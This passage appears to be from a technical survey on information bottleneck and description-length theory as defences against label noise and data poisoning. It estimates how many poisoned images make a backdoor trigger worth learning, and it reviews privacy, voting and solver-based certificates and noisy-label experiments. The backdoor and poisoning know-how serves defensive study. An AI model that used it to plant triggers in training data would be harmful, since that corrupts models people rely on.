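The bound on the generalisation gap stops shrinking with more data when a network memorises label noise. The information the weights store about the training set, I(W;S), is the sum of I(W;X), what they reveal about the inputs, and I(W;Y|X), what they reveal about the labels given the inputs. I(W;Y|X) grows in proportion to the number of examples n when the network memorises random errors. With two classes and 20% noise, each example adds 0.50 nats and the bound stays at 0.50 for any n, so a model with no training errors could still be guessing on new examples. With ten classes the bound is 0.69. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that limiting I(W;Y|X) matters more than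 limiting I(W;X), though they only conjecture that limiting I(W;Y|X) is sufficient.

The bound holds for backdoors but is nearly useless against them. It limits the gap between a model's error on the training set and its error on new examples from the same source, and after an attack that source includes triggered images labelled "cat". A model that classifies these images as cats makes no error on them, so the generalisation gap can be zero even when the attack success rate is 100%.

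### Noise and a trigger, counted in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle allows a direct comparison between the two. Rissanen developed most of it, according to the survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008). The idea is to choose the theory that minimises the length of a two-part code, which consists of the theory and the data described with the theory's help. For labels, the theory is a classifier, and the second part lists the training examples it gets wrong.

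Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, write this for two classes as a search for the classifier h that minimises

$$\beta\,|h| + \log_2\binom{m}{m\,L_S(h)}$$

where |h| is the length of h in bits, m is the number of training examples and L_S(h) is the share that h gets wrong. The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of errors, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to say which set occurred. They call the weight λ. It is β here because it multiplies the quantity that the learner compresses.

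This illustrative calculation assumes 50,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and a learner that finds the shortest two-part code. The code already includes a classifier for the ordinary images. The trigger is a 3×3 patch that always has the same colours and position and never occurs naturally. The attacker stamps it on images that don't show cats and relabels them "cat". The patch's colours take 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 bits, its position (one of 900) takes 9.8 and the target label takes 3.3, so a rule for the trigger takes about 230 bits. This leaves out the few extra bits needed to phrase it as a rule.

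Without the rule, the code has to list the poisoned images as exceptions. The cheapest list names the target label once and then says which images it applies to:

| Poisoned images among 50,000 | Bits to list them | Bits for the patch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138 | 229 |
| 18 | 232 | 229 |
| 100 | 1,039 | 229 |
| 500 | 4,037 | 229 |

If all the other labels are correct, storing the trigger rule takes less information than listing the poisoned images as exceptions once there are at least 18 of them, or about 20 if the rule's overhead is included. With ten poisoned images, the list takes less information, so the ideal learner would ignore the trigger. With 500, or 1% of the data, the list takes almost 18 times as much information as the rule.

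The number of bits needed to store random noise never falls in this way. Wrong labels in 20% of the examples take 1.36 bits per example, or 67,800 bits in all, whether the code stores them in the classifier or in the list. At β = 1 the two options give the same loss, and at any higher β the learner leaves the wrong labels in the list. Achille and Soatto's experiments show the same threshold.

Noise elsewhere in the dataset reduces the savings from learning the trigger, because the list of exceptions is already long and one more entry adds little. With 20% noise, each poisoned image adds only about 5.2 bits to the list, and storing the trigger rule saves bits overall once there are about 45 poisoned images, which is still less than 0.1% of the data.

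Raising β postpones this point. With 500 poisoned images and 20% noise, the rule lowers the training loss by about 2,600 bits and adds 229β to the penalty, so β would have to exceed 11 to keep the trigger out. But the same β applies to the whole classifier. Knowing the true class of every image lowers the loss by 1.97 bits per example, or 98,300 bits in total. At β = 11, the penalty exceeds that reduction if the classifier stores more than about 9,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. An accurate classifier of photographs is unlikely to be that small.

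More data doesn't protect the learner either. If all other labels are correct, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 5 million images lowers the break-even point from 18 poisoned images to 12, because singling out an image in a larger set takes more bits. The number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share, and poison counts in language models are a natural test of this.

The result depends on the assumptions, especially the one about the trigger. A pattern of random pixel values over the whole image takes 24,576 bits to store exactly, and on otherwise correct data, storing the rule would save bits overall only with about 5,400 or more poisoned images. A network can probably recognise such a pattern from a rough copy, which would take far fewer bits. A single yellow square needs only one colour, so it takes fewer bits than the patch. A real network also has no ready-made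 code for "a patch at this position". It learns a detector as numerical weights by gradient descent, and that detector may take more or fewer than 230 bits. In the Xu–Raginsky bound, 230 bits spread over 50,000 examples allow a generalisation gap of at most 0.04, so the trigger has little effect there too.

### What the shortest program does with wrong labels

Some results about MDL learners need no assumption about triggers. Manoj and Srebro (2023, *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*) study a learner that returns the shortest computer program that gets every training label right, including the wrong ones. With two classes and random label noise at rate L*, they prove that its error on new, equally noisy examples tends to 2L*(1 − L*) as the training set grows. At 20% noise that is 32%, compared with 20% for the best possible classifier. Measured against the true labels,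 the program's error is 20% and the best classifier's is zero.

The damage comes from the way the program saves space. A longer program could contain a good classifier and a list of the mislabelled inputs, which would do little harm because new inputs would rarely match the list. But describing whole inputs takes many bits. The program needs only m·H(L*) bits, plus small terms, if it contains the classifier and a random-looking function that happens to flip the right training labels. A random function that flips the labels of a fifth of its inputs matches a given set of errors with probability 2^(−m·H(L*)), so among about 2^(m·H(L*)) such functions one should fit, and the program stores only its number. That function then flips a fifth of the predictions on new inputs as well.

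So compressing the weights helps only if the learner is allowed to misfit some training labels. In Manoj and Srebro's setting it must fit every training label, and compression makes the memorisation worse. Their learner is also idealised, because the shortest program can't be computed in general and the one in the proof would take doubly exponential time to run. Real networks are less extreme, but *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) cites work showing that memorised noise significantly degrades test performance in typical deep learning, though it is nearly harmless in some special settings.

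Manoj and Srebro also have a result that doesn't assume that label noise is random. If some program has error L* on the data distribution, the limiting error of their learner is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)). At L* = 20% this is 39%, compared with 50% from the Xu–Raginsky bound. They don't know whether the learner's error ever reaches their bound.

Zhu and Srebro let the learner make training errors and compute, for each β, the worst error to which it can converge under any description language and any source of data. For β up to 1 this is 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/β), where L* is the error of the best short classifier, and for larger β it is the solution of a similar equation. If L* is 20%, the worst case is 63% at β = 0.5, 39% at β = 1, 27% at β = 2 and 21% at β = 10. To be sure of approaching 20%, β has to grow with the number of examples m, but more slowly than m/log m. If β exceeds about 10m, the learner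 can underfit so badly that it does no better than chance.

The worst cases depend on errors that are related to the input. In one construction, each input contains one good clue to the label and infinitely many mediocre ones. By chance, one of the mediocre clues fits the training set much better than its true accuracy would suggest, and the learner prefers it to the good one. With purely random label noise, β = 1 is enough for the learner to approach the best classifier as the training set grows, though no guarantee covers how much data that takes. An attacker who picks which examples to corrupt can relate the errors to the inputs, so the worst-case figures are the relevant ones for poisoning.

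Zhu and Srebro's bound is smallest when β is the square root of m/(|h*| + log₂ m), where m is the number of training examples and |h*| is the length of the good classifier in bits. For 50,000 examples and a 10,000-bit classifier, β is about 2.2. Their theorem covers only two classes, but with this β in the illustration above, the weights would not store the random noise and would store the patch once there were about 100 poisoned images.

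A larger β would not make the guarantee itself more useful against a backdoor. Suppose 1% of the images in a two-class dataset carry the trigger and a wrong label. A classifier that ignores the trigger has an error of 1% on this source, and under the theorem the learner will eventually do about as well. A classifier that follows the trigger has zero error, so it also satisfies the guarantee.

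## Theory: guarantees against examples an attacker has chosen

Mutual information is an average over random draws of the data, so a limit on I(W;S) or I(X;Z) guarantees nothing about a training set an attacker has chosen. Some guarantees hold for every training set, and a few of them support the idea that a learner with less capacity is harder to poison, but VIB training alone does not meet their conditions.

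### A learner that one example can flip

Suppose a learner returns a good classifier unless the training set includes an image with a certain pattern of coloured squares, in which case it returns the same classifier with its answers reversed. If one random image in a billion shows this pattern, a random training set of 50,000 images contains it with probability 0.00005, and I(W;S) is the entropy of that event, about 0.0008 bits. The Xu–Raginsky bound then limits the average generalisation gap to less than 0.0001. This is correct because random training sets almost never contain the pattern, but an attacker who inserts one such image gets the reversed classifier every time.

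If the pattern never occurs naturally, I(W;S) is exactly zero and the attack still works. Adding the same switch to any other learner raises its I(W;S) by at most 0.0008 bits, so no practical limit on I(W;S) would rule it out.

The VIB penalty has a similar gap because it is an average over the training examples. If the encoder uses 20 extra bits for one poisoned image out of 50,000, the average rises by 0.0004 bits.

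### Differential privacy

Differential privacy closes this gap by limiting the effect of every possible example. A learner with random noise in its training is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any set A of models,

$$P(W \in A \mid S) \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\, P(W \in A \mid S')$$

Differential privacy was developed to protect personal data, where it means that the trained model reveals little about whether any one person was in the dataset. Against poisoning, it means that changing one example can multiply the probability of the attacker's preferred outcome by at most e^ε. The learner with the switch does not satisfy this definition at any ε, because one image raises the probability of a reversed classifier from zero to one.

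A clean training set can be turned into one with k poisoned examples by changing one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a given output by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. With 20 poisoned examples, the factor is 7.4 at ε = 0.1 and about 4.9 × 10⁸ at ε = 1. If the output the attacker wants would appear in 1% of training runs on clean data, 20 poisoned examples can raise that to at most 7.4% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection.

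The event can be "the model labels this triggered dog as a cat", so the guarantee covers backdoors as well as targeted poisons, as long as a model trained on clean data would usually label the triggered dog correctly.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) states the result in terms of an attack cost, which falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. If the cost can't be negative, k poisoned examples can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. Cutting it to a hundredth therefore takes at least 47 poisoned examples at ε = 0.1, but may take only five at ε = 1.

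A defender can turn group privacy into a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes a particular prediction. Suppose that there are two labels, and that the defender trains the model many times with fresh noise and takes the most common answer. If that answer appears in a share p of the runs, k changed examples can raise the share of the other answer to at most (1 − p)e^(kε). The majority can't flip while this stays below one half:

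| Poisoned examples | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Agreement needed | Factor at ε = 1 | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 54.8% | 2.7 | 81.6% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 69.7% | 148 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 93.2% | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 99.9999999% |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.998% | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | out of reach |

Confirming the agreement for 20 examples at ε = 1 would take billions of training runs.

These figures are for the pure form of the definition. Neural networks usually get a weaker form, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. It comes from DP-SGD, which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and then adds Gaussian noise. Ma and colleagues show that with δ above zero, a finite number of poisoned examples might bring the attack cost to zero.

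*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reduces the loss by tracking the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of a single pair. It also adds noise both in training and to the test input, which gives certificates on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input. The guarantee covers only small changes to the test input, so it excludes a conspicuous sticker.

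### What happens when someone attacks private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private linear models. In one test, a model with ε = 0.1 learned from the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted it to classify a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. By changing at most 100 records, the attack pushed the attacker's loss below the value at which the model is undecided. In every test the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues leave open whether private learning protects better than the theorem guarantees or the attacks were too weak.

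Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested backdoors in neural networks. They stamped a 4×4 patch on half the images of one class and relabelled them as another. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an attack success rate of 98.1%. Adding more noise in DP-SGD lowered both figures, at rates that depended on the optimiser. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attacker controlled about 2,500 examples. Even at ε = 0.1 the group-privacy factor would be e^250, which is too large for the theorem to explain any protection the noise gave in these tests.

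Earlier researchers had suspected that DP-SGD's resistance to poisoning came from its clipping or other settings rather than from privacy. In PATE, another private method, "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on labels for a "student" model. Razmi and colleagues similarly attribute much of PATE's resistance to this splitting and voting.

### Information penalties and privacy

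A VIB model is not differentially private, because its noise goes into the activations and nothing limits how far one example's gradient can move the weights. Training a VIB with DP-SGD would give a guarantee, but that guarantee would come from DP-SGD and would be just as strong without the bottleneck.

A penalty on the information in the weights comes much closer. Replace I(W;S) by the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights and a fixed prior r(w), the same replacement that VIB makes for Z. Let L_S(w) be the total training loss. The distribution over weights that minimises the expected loss plus β times the divergence is then

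$$q(w \mid S) \ \propto\ r(w)\, e^{-L_S(w)/\beta}$$

This is the exponential mechanism, a standard construction in differential privacy. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and B, changing one example changes L_S(w) by at most B. That changes the exponential by a factor of at most e^(B/β) and the normalising constant by at most the same factor, so the learner is private with ε = 2B/β. Stronger compression of the weights therefore gives stronger protection here, whatever the examples are.

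This guarantee greatly limits what a network can learn. If the loss counts errors, B is 1 and ε = 0.1 requires β = 20. On 50,000 images in ten classes, a perfect classifier avoids 45,000 errors compared with guessing, so training favours it only if it needs less than 2,250 nats of information, or about 3,200 bits. That is even less than the 9,000 bits that already seemed too few for photographs. Real training also breaks both assumptions, because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit and gradient descent does not draw its weights from this distribution. Achille and Soatto's noise doesn't restore the guarantee, because they fit it to a training set that the attacker may have altered, whereas a private learner sets its noise by the largest effect that any example could have.

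### Capacity and the poisoned share

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) come closest to proving that low capacity helps against a targeted poison. They measure capacity by the VC dimension of the set of classifiers the learner chooses from. This is the largest number d such that, for some d points, the set contains a classifier for each of the 2^d ways to assign two labels. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but never all sixteen labellings of four points.

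The attacker sees the training set and the test input, and can replace up to a fraction η of the training examples. If a classifier in the set makes no errors on clean data, some algorithm guarantees an error proportional to d × η, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm splits the training set into about 7ηn groups, where n is the number of examples and η is the fraction the attacker controls. It trains a separate classifier on each group and lets them vote. With 50,000 examples and η = 0.1%, the attacker controls 50 examples and there are 350 groups of about 143. Each poisoned example can affect only one group. To flip a vote, the attacker needs at least 175 wrong classifiers, so at least 125 of those trained on clean groups must be wrong on that input. If a classifier trained on 143 clean examples has average error e, the vote can flip on at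 most a fraction 350e/125 = 2.8e of the inputs. For a good learner, e is proportional to d/143, or about 7dη, so the final error is at most a constant times dη.

For the other half, suppose there are d rare points with unrelated labels, each making up about η/2 of the data. The attacker can usually replace every training example of any one of these points, so the learner has to guess its label. Together, the d points make up a share of the data proportional to dη.

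Poisoning does more damage when no classifier in the set is perfect, as with ordinary label noise. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best classifier. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomised learner can do better, and that the best achievable excess error is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, ignoring constants, that is 10%, compared with 1% when some classifier is perfect. The paper's learner picks a classifier with probability proportional to the exponential of minus its training loss, the same mechanism as in the previous subsection. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits in advance.

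A limit on I(X;Z) does not restrict the VC dimension, which depends on everything the learner could output and is fixed before it sees any data. One bit can hold the output of any two-class classifier, so even a cap of one bit per image leaves the VC dimension unlimited. Real network architectures have a finite but large VC dimension. A network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so a single poisoned image in a training set of that size brings dη to at least 1.

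A hard cap of b bits on the length of the weights does limit the VC dimension d to at most b, because b bits can encode at most 2^b classifiers and labelling d points in every possible way takes 2^d. Even with a cap of 10,000 bits, which gives d ≤ 10,000, dη reaches 1 at five poisoned images in 50,000. The cap also has to hold for every training set, whereas I(W;S) is an average over training sets.

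Low capacity also does not protect by itself, because the upper bound depends on the voting algorithm, which produces certificates for any kind of model. If 300 of the 350 groups vote for the same answer, changing 124 examples can't flip the result. A defender could train a VIB on each group and get valid certificates, but each VIB would have only 143 training examples, or about 14 at η = 1%.

### Spare capacity and backdoors

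For backdoors, total capacity matters less than the capacity left over once the model has learned the real task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) calls this memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of abnormal inputs that the available classifiers can label in any way while still classifying normal data correctly, and it never exceeds the VC dimension.

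If the corner pixels of handwritten digits are always black, clean data don't constrain the weights a linear classifier gives them. An attacker can therefore influence those weights by lighting up a corner in some training images and changing their labels. In general, if the data occupy s of d dimensions, a linear classifier's memorisation capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what normal data look like.

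Manoj and Blum assume that the true rule is among the available classifiers, that clean labels are correct and that the learner minimises training error. Under these assumptions, a backdoor exists exactly when the memorisation capacity for the attacker's possible triggers is at least one. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples. Hanneke and colleagues' bound depends instead on the share of examples that are poisoned, because their voting learner can outvote a fixed number of poisoned examples by adding groups as the dataset grows, which a learner that must fit every example cannot do.

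Memorisation capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through a fixed point, provided the data fill a whole convex region and the triggered inputs stay inside it. But for classifiers on a line that may switch their answer more often than the true rule does, it is above zero even when the data cover the whole line.

VIB doesn't meet the condition, because triggered images have zero probability under clean data, so responding to them adds nothing to the penalty on that data. A cap on the information in the weights could in principle remove the spare capacity. But it would have to leave fewer spare bits than the trigger rule needs, about 230 for the small patch in the earlier example, and nobody knows that precisely how many bits a good image classifier needs.

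One of Manoj and Blum's results shows a regulariser helping. Suppose that a linear classifier separates the clean classes with a wide margin, and that the trigger moves an image by no more than that margin. A learner with a suitable limit on the size of its weights then can't fit a training set that contains enough poisoned examples. Its training loss stays above zero, so the defender can tell that something is wrong, but the model doesn't learn to ignore the trigger. The defender still has to find the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum show that, when the learner knows which kinds of triggers are possible, filtering out these examples is statistically about as hard as learning a model that resists the triggers.

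### Certificates for trained networks

The results so far provide little information about an ordinary network after a single training run. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies such networks by working out what training would produce from every possible poisoned dataset within the attacker's budget. This is normally intractable because each dataset gives a different trained model.

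One approach uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how an extremely wide network trains. With the right loss function, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classical method whose solution satisfies a known set of equations. Those equations make it possible to combine choosing the worst poison and training on it into one optimisation problem. A solver then finds a lower limit on the correct answer's score over all permitted poisons. If that limit is above zero, no permitted poison can change the prediction.

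The certificate assumes that:

- the network is infinitely wide, or wide enough for the approximation to hold with high probability;
- training uses a soft-margin loss, as in a support vector machine, and not cross-entropy;
- the attacker alters the features of some examples by a bounded amount and leaves the labels alone;
- there are few labelled examples, because the problem has (m + 1)² + 5m variables for m of them.

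With 20 labelled examples that is 541 variables, and with 50,000 it would be about 2.5 billion. Gosch and colleagues therefore worked on graphs, such as citation networks, where a few labelled nodes are enough. With ten labelled nodes per class, they could certify some predictions even when the attacker could alter all the labelled nodes slightly. Comparison with real attacks showed that the certificates were close to exact for small changes and looser for large ones.

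A VIB falls outside these assumptions because it uses cross-entropy, a noisy encoder and a KL penalty. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) applies more broadly. It bounds the effect of poisoning on any model trained with methods such as stochastic gradient descent, for an attacker who can change a limited number of inputs and labels arbitrarily. Its certificates are sound, meaning that an attacker within these limits cannot change a certified prediction, but some safe predictions may go uncertified. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to remove this weakness for standard training. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) bases backdoor certificates on f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence.

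No certificate for an IB or VIB objective appears to exist as of October 2026. Gosch and colleagues' list of poisoning certificates includes private learners, voting ensembles, decision trees and several other methods, but no bottleneck. The closest recent work on IB and backdoors, *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), uses IB to study how backdoored models train. Since VIB models train by gradient descent, the 2024 method could in principle certify one and compare it with the same network at β = 0. This would test directly whether a bottleneck reduces the worst damage a poison can do.

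## Experiments: mislabelled data

Plain IB training does not reliably protect a model from wrong labels, and in some tests it does worse than ordinary training. The methods that do resist label noise mostly separate good examples from bad ones or limit how directly the labels affect the weights. Compressing the representation seems to add little to either approach.

### VIB on noisy images

*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough* compares VIB at β = 0.01 with an ordinary ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. With 40% asymmetric noise in the training labels, VIB classifies 73.80% of the test images correctly and the ordinary network 77.78%. With 50% symmetric noise, VIB scores 10.0%, the same as random guessing, and the ordinary network 79.4%.

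The paper's appendix gives different VIB scores for the same two settings, 79.27% under asymmetric noise and 72.58% under symmetric noise, both averaged over three runs. The 73.80% also appears as VIB's score on another dataset, the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, where 40.21% of the annotators' labels are wrong, so it probably ended up in the asymmetric column by mistake. If the appendix is right, VIB is slightly ahead of the ordinary network under asymmetric noise and about seven points behind under symmetric noise.

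The ordinary network's 79.4% may not be a fair baseline either. *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lists the same figure for ordinary training at that noise level, but for an 18-layer network, and credits it to earlier work. If the 2025 comparison borrowed that figure, VIB and its baseline were trained with different recipes, and that difference alone could account for several percentage points.

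A cleaner comparison would change only the KL penalty. The closest is a plot of the representations that VIB learned from the "worst" labels with and without the penalty. The penalty made the clusters of images more compact and slightly lowered accuracy. This fits the theory, because a compact cluster can form around a training label whether or not the label is right.

On CIFAR-10N as a whole, VIB scores 86.11% when 9% of the labels are wrong, about 83.7% when 17–18% are wrong, and 73.80% on the "worst" labels. A variant that estimates I(X;Z) more flexibly, without VIB's fixed Gaussian prior, scores 73.51% on the "worst" labels, so VIB's crude estimate of I(X;Z) is probably not the main problem.

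Changing the prediction term helps much more. Generalised cross-entropy is a loss that gives less weight to examples when the model assigns their training label a low probability. Using this loss for the prediction term raises VIB's accuracy from 72.58% to 84.82% at 50% symmetric noise, and from 73.80% to 78.88% on the "worst" labels.

### A collapse that the theory does not predict

A VIB model with 10% accuracy on ten classes has stopped using its input. The learnability formula does not explain this, because the β in the experiment was at least twenty times smaller than the threshold.

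In the paper's version of symmetric noise, half of the labels are replaced with a random class, which may happen to be the right one, so about 45% end up wrong. Knowing an image's true class then lowers the expected loss by 0.63 nats. Storing that class takes 2.30 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.023 at β = 0.01. A model that recognises the classes therefore does far better on the objective than one that ignores the image, but training failed to reach it.

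One possible reason is that gradient descent can get stuck where the model ignores the image. Once the KL penalty has pushed the encoder's output for every image onto the prior, z is pure noise. The decoder gains nothing from using z, so its weights on z shrink towards zero, and the encoder then stops getting any signal from the labels. The penalty acts on all 128 coordinates of Z from the first step, while the signal from the labels starts out weak, and wrong labels weaken it further. Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, which they avoided by raising β gradually.

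This explanation is untested, and the appendix results complicate it. VIB's 72.58% has a spread of only 1.63 points over three runs, so none of those runs can have collapsed. However, the appendix result may be for a β smaller than 0.01, since the experiments covered values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Several runs at β = 0.01 from different random starting weights, some with a gradual increase in β, would show whether the failure comes from a bad start.

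### Wrong labels in a graph

The same paper tests the graph information bottleneck (GIB) on Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's topic. GIB limits the information that the representation keeps about each paper's words and citations. The training set had 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, with 40% label noise.

GIB's test accuracy fell from 69.5% to 55.1% between the 20th and 100th passes through the training data. This fits the earlier account that a network learns the classes first and memorises individual labels later, with or without a bottleneck.

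The appendix reports 71.60% accuracy for GIB on Cora with 40% uniform noise. That figure presumably comes from the pass that did best on a held-out validation set. If so, stopping at the right moment adds about 16 points. The experiment doesn't compare GIB with an ordinary graph network, so it can't show whether the bottleneck slows memorisation, speeds it up or has no effect.

### LaT-IB: two encoders and a sorting step

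The paper's remedy is LaT-IB, short for label-noise resistant information bottleneck. It has two encoders that feed one shared decoder. One encoder, S, is supposed to learn from the correct labels, and the other, T, to absorb the wrong ones. The objective is

$$-I(Y;S,T) + \beta\, I(X;S,T) + \gamma\, I(S;T|Y)$$

The first term rewards S and T for jointly predicting the training label, and the second compresses both. The third penalises anything S and T share beyond the label.

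Nothing in this formula says which encoder should get the correct labels, because swapping S and T leaves its value unchanged. The information has to come from elsewhere. LaT-IB relies on the tendency of neural networks to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, a pattern for which Harutyunyan also cites evidence. Training has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** S trains on the whole dataset with ordinary cross-entropy, so that it can recognise the classes before it starts memorising.
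2. **Knowledge injection.** Within each class, the method ranks examples by S's loss on the training label and by how far apart the two encoders place the image. Examples with a low loss and a small distance form a clean set, and those with a high loss and a large distance form a noise set. S trains on the clean set and T on the noise set, both with the given labels. The remaining examples train both encoders, with the model's own predictions as labels. A further term pushes S and T apart on the clean and noise sets and together on the rest. The KL penalty starts here.
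3. **Robust training.** Both encoders now train on everything, but each example counts mainly towards the encoder that already fits its label better. A small additional network learns to tell whether an S and a T came from the same image, and the encoders learn to make this impossible, which stands in for the third term of the objective. For image datasets, the method also blends the model's predictions into the training labels every few passes.

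On Cora with 40% uniform noise, the two encoders behave roughly as intended. T gradually fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, while S levels off at about 65% training accuracy, close to the share of correct labels.

LaT-IB is far more accurate than VIB, but it isn't clear that the bottleneck is responsible. LaT-IB also uses label correction, adjustments for class bias and training on patchwork mixtures of images, all of which help against label noise without a bottleneck. Leaving out the second or third phase lowers accuracy, and the third matters more for images and the second for graphs. LaT-IB became more accurate as β fell, and training collapsed when β was large. So the improvement over VIB seems to come from sorting and relabelling examples, and compression lowers accuracy here as it does in VIB.

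The evidence on graphs is more mixed. On Pubmed, another citation network, LaT-IB scores 72.20% with 40% uniform noise, against 62.67% for GIB. On Cora with 20% uniform noise, plain GIB scores slightly higher than LaT-IB, 75.37% against 74.30%, but the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. The labelled sets are tiny, and some methods vary by more than ten percentage points between runs.

### Cleaning the labels first

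The LaT-IB paper argues that sorting and compression should happen together, because correcting the labels first and then training a VIB loses information. Its image results support this only when most labels are correct. The table gives test accuracy for VIB alone, for VIB trained on labels cleaned by ProMix, and for LaT-IB. ProMix is an existing method that selects examples whose labels are probably correct and concentrates on them.

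| Training labels | Noise level | VIB | ProMix, then VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-10N (real mistakes) | about 8% | 76.28% | 85.47% | 88.49% |
| CIFAR-10N, "aggregate" | 9% | 86.11% | 92.35% | 94.17% |
| CIFAR-10N, "random 1" | 17% | 83.69% | 92.59% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 81.49% | 92.98% | 94.56% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 53.86% | 71.89% | 75.79% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 40% | 79.27% | 91.87% | 88.89% |
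| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40% | 73.80% | 91.24% | 87.95% |
| CIFAR-100N (real mistakes) | 40% | 53.29% | 63.91% | 63.59% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 50% | 72.58% | 92.40% | 91.13% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 50% | 44.25% | 69.77% | 67.28% |

LaT-IB does better in every row with 20% noise or less, and cleaning the data first does better in every row with 40% or more, though the two are nearly equal on CIFAR-100N. Cleaning first is much slower, taking 14.5 hours of training against 5.2 for LaT-IB, even with ProMix cut short to save time.

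The theorem behind the claim is weak. It gives a lower bound on how often the second model in a pipeline disagrees with a one-stage model that removes noise equally well:

$$P(\text{disagreement}) \ \ge\ \frac{H(Y'|X) - 1}{\log_2(k-1)}$$

Here Y′ is the corrected label and k is the number of classes. The theorem defines Y′ as a function of the inputs, so H(Y′|X) is zero and the lower bound is negative, which any two models satisfy. If Y′ also depended on the original noisy labels, the bound would be positive only if more than one bit of uncertainty remained in each corrected label. Even then, it would limit how often the models could agree but would not show which one was right.

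In a separate test, a VIB trained on labels cleaned by ELR+, another denoising method, often scored lower than ELR+ alone. The paper takes this as evidence against two-stage training, but it is also evidence against the bottleneck stage itself. All the competitors in the paper's main tables use some version of IB. The tables therefore omit ProMix alone and ELR+ alone, the most useful comparisons for anyone who only wants accurate predictions.

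### Altered test images on top of wrong labels

The LaT-IB paper also claims that the method resists adversarial examples, even after training on noisy labels. It tests this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the loss gradient to shift each pixel once, by a fixed amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss. On models trained with the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, an ε of 0.05 reduces VIB's accuracy from 73.80% to 43.29% and LaT-IB's from 87.95% to 64.36%. At an ε of 0.2, accuracy is 32.17% for VIB and 43.91% for LaT-IB.

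FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only one step along the gradient. VIB models of handwritten digits also did well under FGSM, but did worse when Korshunova and colleagues attacked them with 40 small steps and many random restarts. The stronger attack showed that the models had the misleading gradients described earlier, a problem called gradient obfuscation.

Under the strongest attacks tested on CIFAR-10, which could change each pixel by about 0.03, the ordinary networks fell to zero accuracy and the best bottleneck model kept 15.8%. That model's loss, plotted around a test image, was nearly flat over wide areas, so the gradient was little use to the attack.

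If LaT-IB's experiments use the same pixel scale, its 43.91% at a shift of 0.2 would mean far greater robustness than that, against an attack more than six times as large. A multi-step attack with random restarts would probably lower the figure a lot, but nobody appears to have tried one. The comparison with the pipelines also favours LaT-IB, because the FGSM attack hit both pipeline stages and the VIB models learned from the output of a denoising model that was under attack.

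Korshunova and colleagues also built a small problem with two features. The sign of the first feature always matches the label, and its value ranges up to ten units from zero. The sign of the second matches the label only 90% of the time, and its value stays within one unit of zero. An ideal IB model would store only the sign of the first feature, which takes one bit. The trained VIB model also used the second feature, so shifting that feature by one unit was enough to make the model misclassify examples.

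### Compressing features by dropping them

Chen and colleagues argue that the standard IB objective is unsuited to noisy labels. IB assumes that the representation gets information about the label only through the input, so I(Y;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z), and limiting I(X;Z) also limits I(Y;Z). In a trained network, label information can also come from the weights, which were trained on those labels. A representation can then hold little information about the input and still match the wrong label, as in the earlier example of a one-bit representation that memorises every mistake.

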